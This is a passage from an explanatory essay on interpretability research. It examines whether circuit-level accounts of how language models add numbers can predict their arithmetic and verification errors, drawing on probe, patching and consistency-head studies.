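Two explanations can also disagree about a model's internal workings while predicting identical answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are each true or false, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. More than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether they matched the network's causal structure, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

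For example, suppose a network reports whether exactly one of A and B is true. It might check that at least one is true and then rule out both, or it might check for A without B and then for B without A. The two methods agree on all four possible inputs, so the network's answers alone cannot show which one it uses.

Wrong answers can help decide between two explanations of a model's arithmetic only if the explanations predict different answers on some inputs. Two explanations of addition could realistically agree on every input tested so far and differ on others, since there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and Baeumel and colleagues' five datasets contain only 500 sums. Redundant components are a harder problem. Several attention heads in one of the small addition models delivered the same borrow, so circuits that kept different heads might make the same predictions.

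Wu and colleagues had already taken a relaxed view of such cases. They note that the tiny network above can be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways, and they see this as a consequence of how linear algebra works. Which of two equivalent accounts is right may not matter for forecasting wrong sums, but it matters much more for repairing the model, because the repair has to change a part that the model uses. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework in which an explanation must satisfy several complementary criteria, and reproducing errors could be one of them.

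### Difficulty and near ties

One way to predict errors without looking inside a model is to assume that sums with more carries go wrong more often. In Baeumel and colleagues' results, the three models that write one digit at a time got the first digit wrong in 20% to 29% of sums like 256 + 142, which have no carries, but in at most 4% of sums like 236 + 125, which have one. The lookahead rule predicts this difference because the tens digits in the first kind add to 9, whereas counting carries predicts the opposite.

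The lookahead rule predicts errors better than counting carries does. But someone could read a list of wrong answers, notice that columns adding to 9 cause errors, and make the same predictions without knowing how the model carries. The rule also offers an explanation for the pattern, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

The margin between the model's two highest logits can also predict errors. If a model starts its answer to 147 + 255 with 3, but 4 has almost the same logit, the answer is doubtful whatever caused the near tie. Unlike a carry count, the margin is available only after the model has run on the problem.

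An account of carrying can be correct without predicting errors better than the margin does. If the carry is uncertain, the logits of 3 and 4 should be close, so a carrying problem may cause errors by making the margin small. Comparing only sums with equal margins would then hide this effect. A better test is whether the account can predict which sums will have small margins.

### Probes that detect wrong sums

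Probes can predict errors even more directly. Sun and colleagues used a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions and read its activity just before it wrote the sum of two three-digit numbers. Some of their detectors used one probe to predict the hundreds digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct one, and flagged an error if the two disagreed. Another detector was a small network trained directly to predict whether the first digit was right.

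Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. The test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a detector that always gave the same verdict would have scored 50%. The results were similar for subtraction and for another model, Phi-3.

The detectors also worked on word problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. The researchers kept the problems that need only addition and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps. When the model could write its reasoning freely, the best detector, trained on numbers of up to five digits, was 72% accurate.

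This is useful evidence that the model represents sums similarly in different settings, but it doesn't identify what causes the errors. Detectors were close to chance in the early layers and became accurate only in the later ones, where the model's answer is nearly complete. At that point, a pair of probes can identify the exact wrong digit, the strongest kind of prediction on the scale used earlier, without revealing how the error arose or anything about carries.

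The probes might also rely on something else that accompanies errors, such as a tens column adding to 9 or a small margin. Sun and colleagues didn't compare their detectors with predictions based on difficulty or margins. They also didn't change any activity to test whether the information the probes found affects the answer.

The researchers checked whether the probes were simply doing the addition themselves. Probes could read the digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy in layer 5, but couldn't reliably find the sum until much later layers. They suggest that the later probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has worked out the right answer.

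Gemma's mistakes are a little more informative. It got 3,329 of a larger set of 319,972 sums wrong. All but one of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, about 66% had a wrong tens digit, and about 16% had a wrong units digit. The concentration of errors in the hundreds digit fits the lookahead rule, but it also fits any account in which the first digit is the hardest, since that digit can depend on every column.

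Accuracy on a balanced set can mislead when errors are rare. Gemma got only 1.04% of these sums wrong. A detector with 95% accuracy on both correct and incorrect answers would catch about 99 of the 104 errors in 10,000 sums. It would also flag about 495 correct answers, so only about one in six of its warnings would be correct.

Sun and colleagues used their best detector to choose which steps in word problems to have the model redo. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. When prompted with "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", the model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps, or about 21, and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. Locating the errors was not enough to correct most of them.

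### What makes the inference stronger

How far a result favours one account over another depends on how likely each account made it:

strength of the evidence = P(result if the account is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

For example, the lookahead rule gives a 50% chance of a wrong first digit in 147 + 255, while a noisy carry estimate with the fitted noise level of 0.05 gives a 34% chance. A mistake on this sum is only weak evidence for the lookahead rule, because it is only about 1.5 times as likely under that rule. For 151 + 240, the chances are 50% and 4%, so a mistake is more than 12 times as likely under the lookahead rule. Researchers therefore learn much more from testing sums for which the two accounts predict very different error rates than from collecting more mistakes on sums like 147 + 255.

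To make a true forecast, researchers should fix the mechanistic account, the problems and the scoring method before they look at the model's answers. If they need some errors to set a noise level, they can set it on one group of problems and test the forecast on another.

The same ratio measures how strongly correctly predicting an exact wrong answer supports an account. With two numbers below 100, there are 198 possible wrong sums. If an account correctly specifies the one GPT-J writes, the match is 198 times as likely as under random guessing. But 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly ten too low. If the account's prediction is also ten too low, the ratio compared with always guessing that error is only about 2.2.

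Every test therefore needs a baseline that predicts errors without using any internal mechanism. A good one would use the length of the numbers, the number of carries and the model's common mistakes on other problems.

An intervention tests what causes the error. For example, patching the tens circuit in Gemma-2-9B added a carry to a sum that had none. Ideally, researchers could both produce a specific mistake on a sum the model normally solves and remove the same mistake where it occurs naturally. They should also patch random components for comparison, keep the activity within its normal range, and check whether the patch works through a pathway that is normally inactive. When they remove a mistake, they should make sure the patch doesn't supply the finished answer.

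### Why models accept 5 + 8 = 16

*The Validation Gap* comes closer than most arithmetic studies to meeting these standards, though it examines mistakes in checking arithmetic rather than in doing it. Four small models judged whether worked solutions to word problems were valid. A flawed solution might contain the equation 5 + 8 = 16 but give 13 apples as the final answer, or contain the correct equation, 5 + 8 = 13, but give 16 as the final answer.

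The researchers traced circuits for this task, using only examples that the models judged correctly. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' average preference between "valid" and "invalid". The circuits included attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which the paper calls consistency heads, that compare the sum in the equation with the number in the conclusion. In one of these heads, attention between the two numbers' corresponding digits was high when the digits were the same.

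If the models rely on these heads, they should accept a wrong sum when the conclusion repeats it. The researchers tested this with solutions that contained the equation 5 + 8 = 16 and the conclusion that Jane has 16 apples. The table shows how often each model both rejected the flawed solution and accepted a matching correct one.

| Model | Wrong sum in the equation only | Wrong number in the conclusion only | Same wrong number in both |
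|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The prediction held for all four models. All four gave the right sum every time the researchers asked them to add 5 and 8, so an inability to add those numbers doesn't explain the result. General unreliability is also a poor explanation, because Qwen-2.5-Math was nearly perfect on the first two kinds of mistake but failed almost completely on the third.

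The researchers then patched a few consistency heads with activity from solutions whose two numbers didn't match. Patching six heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B greatly improved its detection of the repeated mistake, while patching six random heads did not. But the researchers also multiplied the patched attention by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model. This pushes the heads well beyond their normal activity, so the result is weaker evidence about what they do in an ordinary run.

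Probes could decode the correct sum mainly from the higher layers, after the consistency heads had compared the numbers, which may explain why the models don't use their ability to add. The researchers therefore took activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the correct sum was available, and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the repeated mistake rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on solutions where only the equation was wrong did not fall markedly.

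This repair is more informative than copying in a finished answer because the model gets the correct sum earlier but still has to use it to reject the solution. The researchers also knew from the explanation which information was missing and where to put it. But Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly, so the explanation may not be complete for every model. The timing also doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5-Math both had some information about the sum in their middle layers, yet Phi-3 was the best at catching repeated mistakes and Qwen-2.5-Math the worst.

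The test has other limits. The models only had to add single digits, and the researchers planted the mistakes. The verdict could only be valid or invalid, so predicting that a model would err also predicted its exact answer. Someone might also have guessed, without tracing a circuit, that small models check only whether the numbers match. The tracing was most useful for identifying which heads to patch and which layers to connect.

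### When the errors come from somewhere else

*The Validation Gap* also supports an objection to judging circuits by whether they predict a model's errors. The paper traces a separate circuit for computing 5 + 8, which may accurately describe how the models get 13. It would be unreasonable to reject this circuit because it doesn't predict that the models will accept 16, since that mistake arises elsewhere in the models.

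When a model writes a wrong sum, it might carry correctly but misalign the numbers, or an unrelated component might override the correct result. A circuit that reproduces few of the model's errors may therefore still correctly describe how the model gets other sums right.

Researchers can test this possibility by checking whether the steps in the account go right even when the final answer is wrong, as they should if the errors come from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' probes for the correct hundreds digit offer some support. They were over 90% accurate on a set in which about half the model's answers were wrong. Even if the probes made no mistakes when the model was right, they must have found the correct digit for about four-fifths of the wrong answers. But the probes may have compensated for noise in the model's internal information, and the model may not use the digit they found.

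Stronger evidence would come from finding and disabling the part that interferes. If the account of addition is right, the model should then give the correct sum on problems it used to get wrong, without activity copied from a correct answer. Until someone finds that part, "the error came from elsewhere" is only a possible explanation, and anyone could use it to defend any account of addition against any wrong answer.
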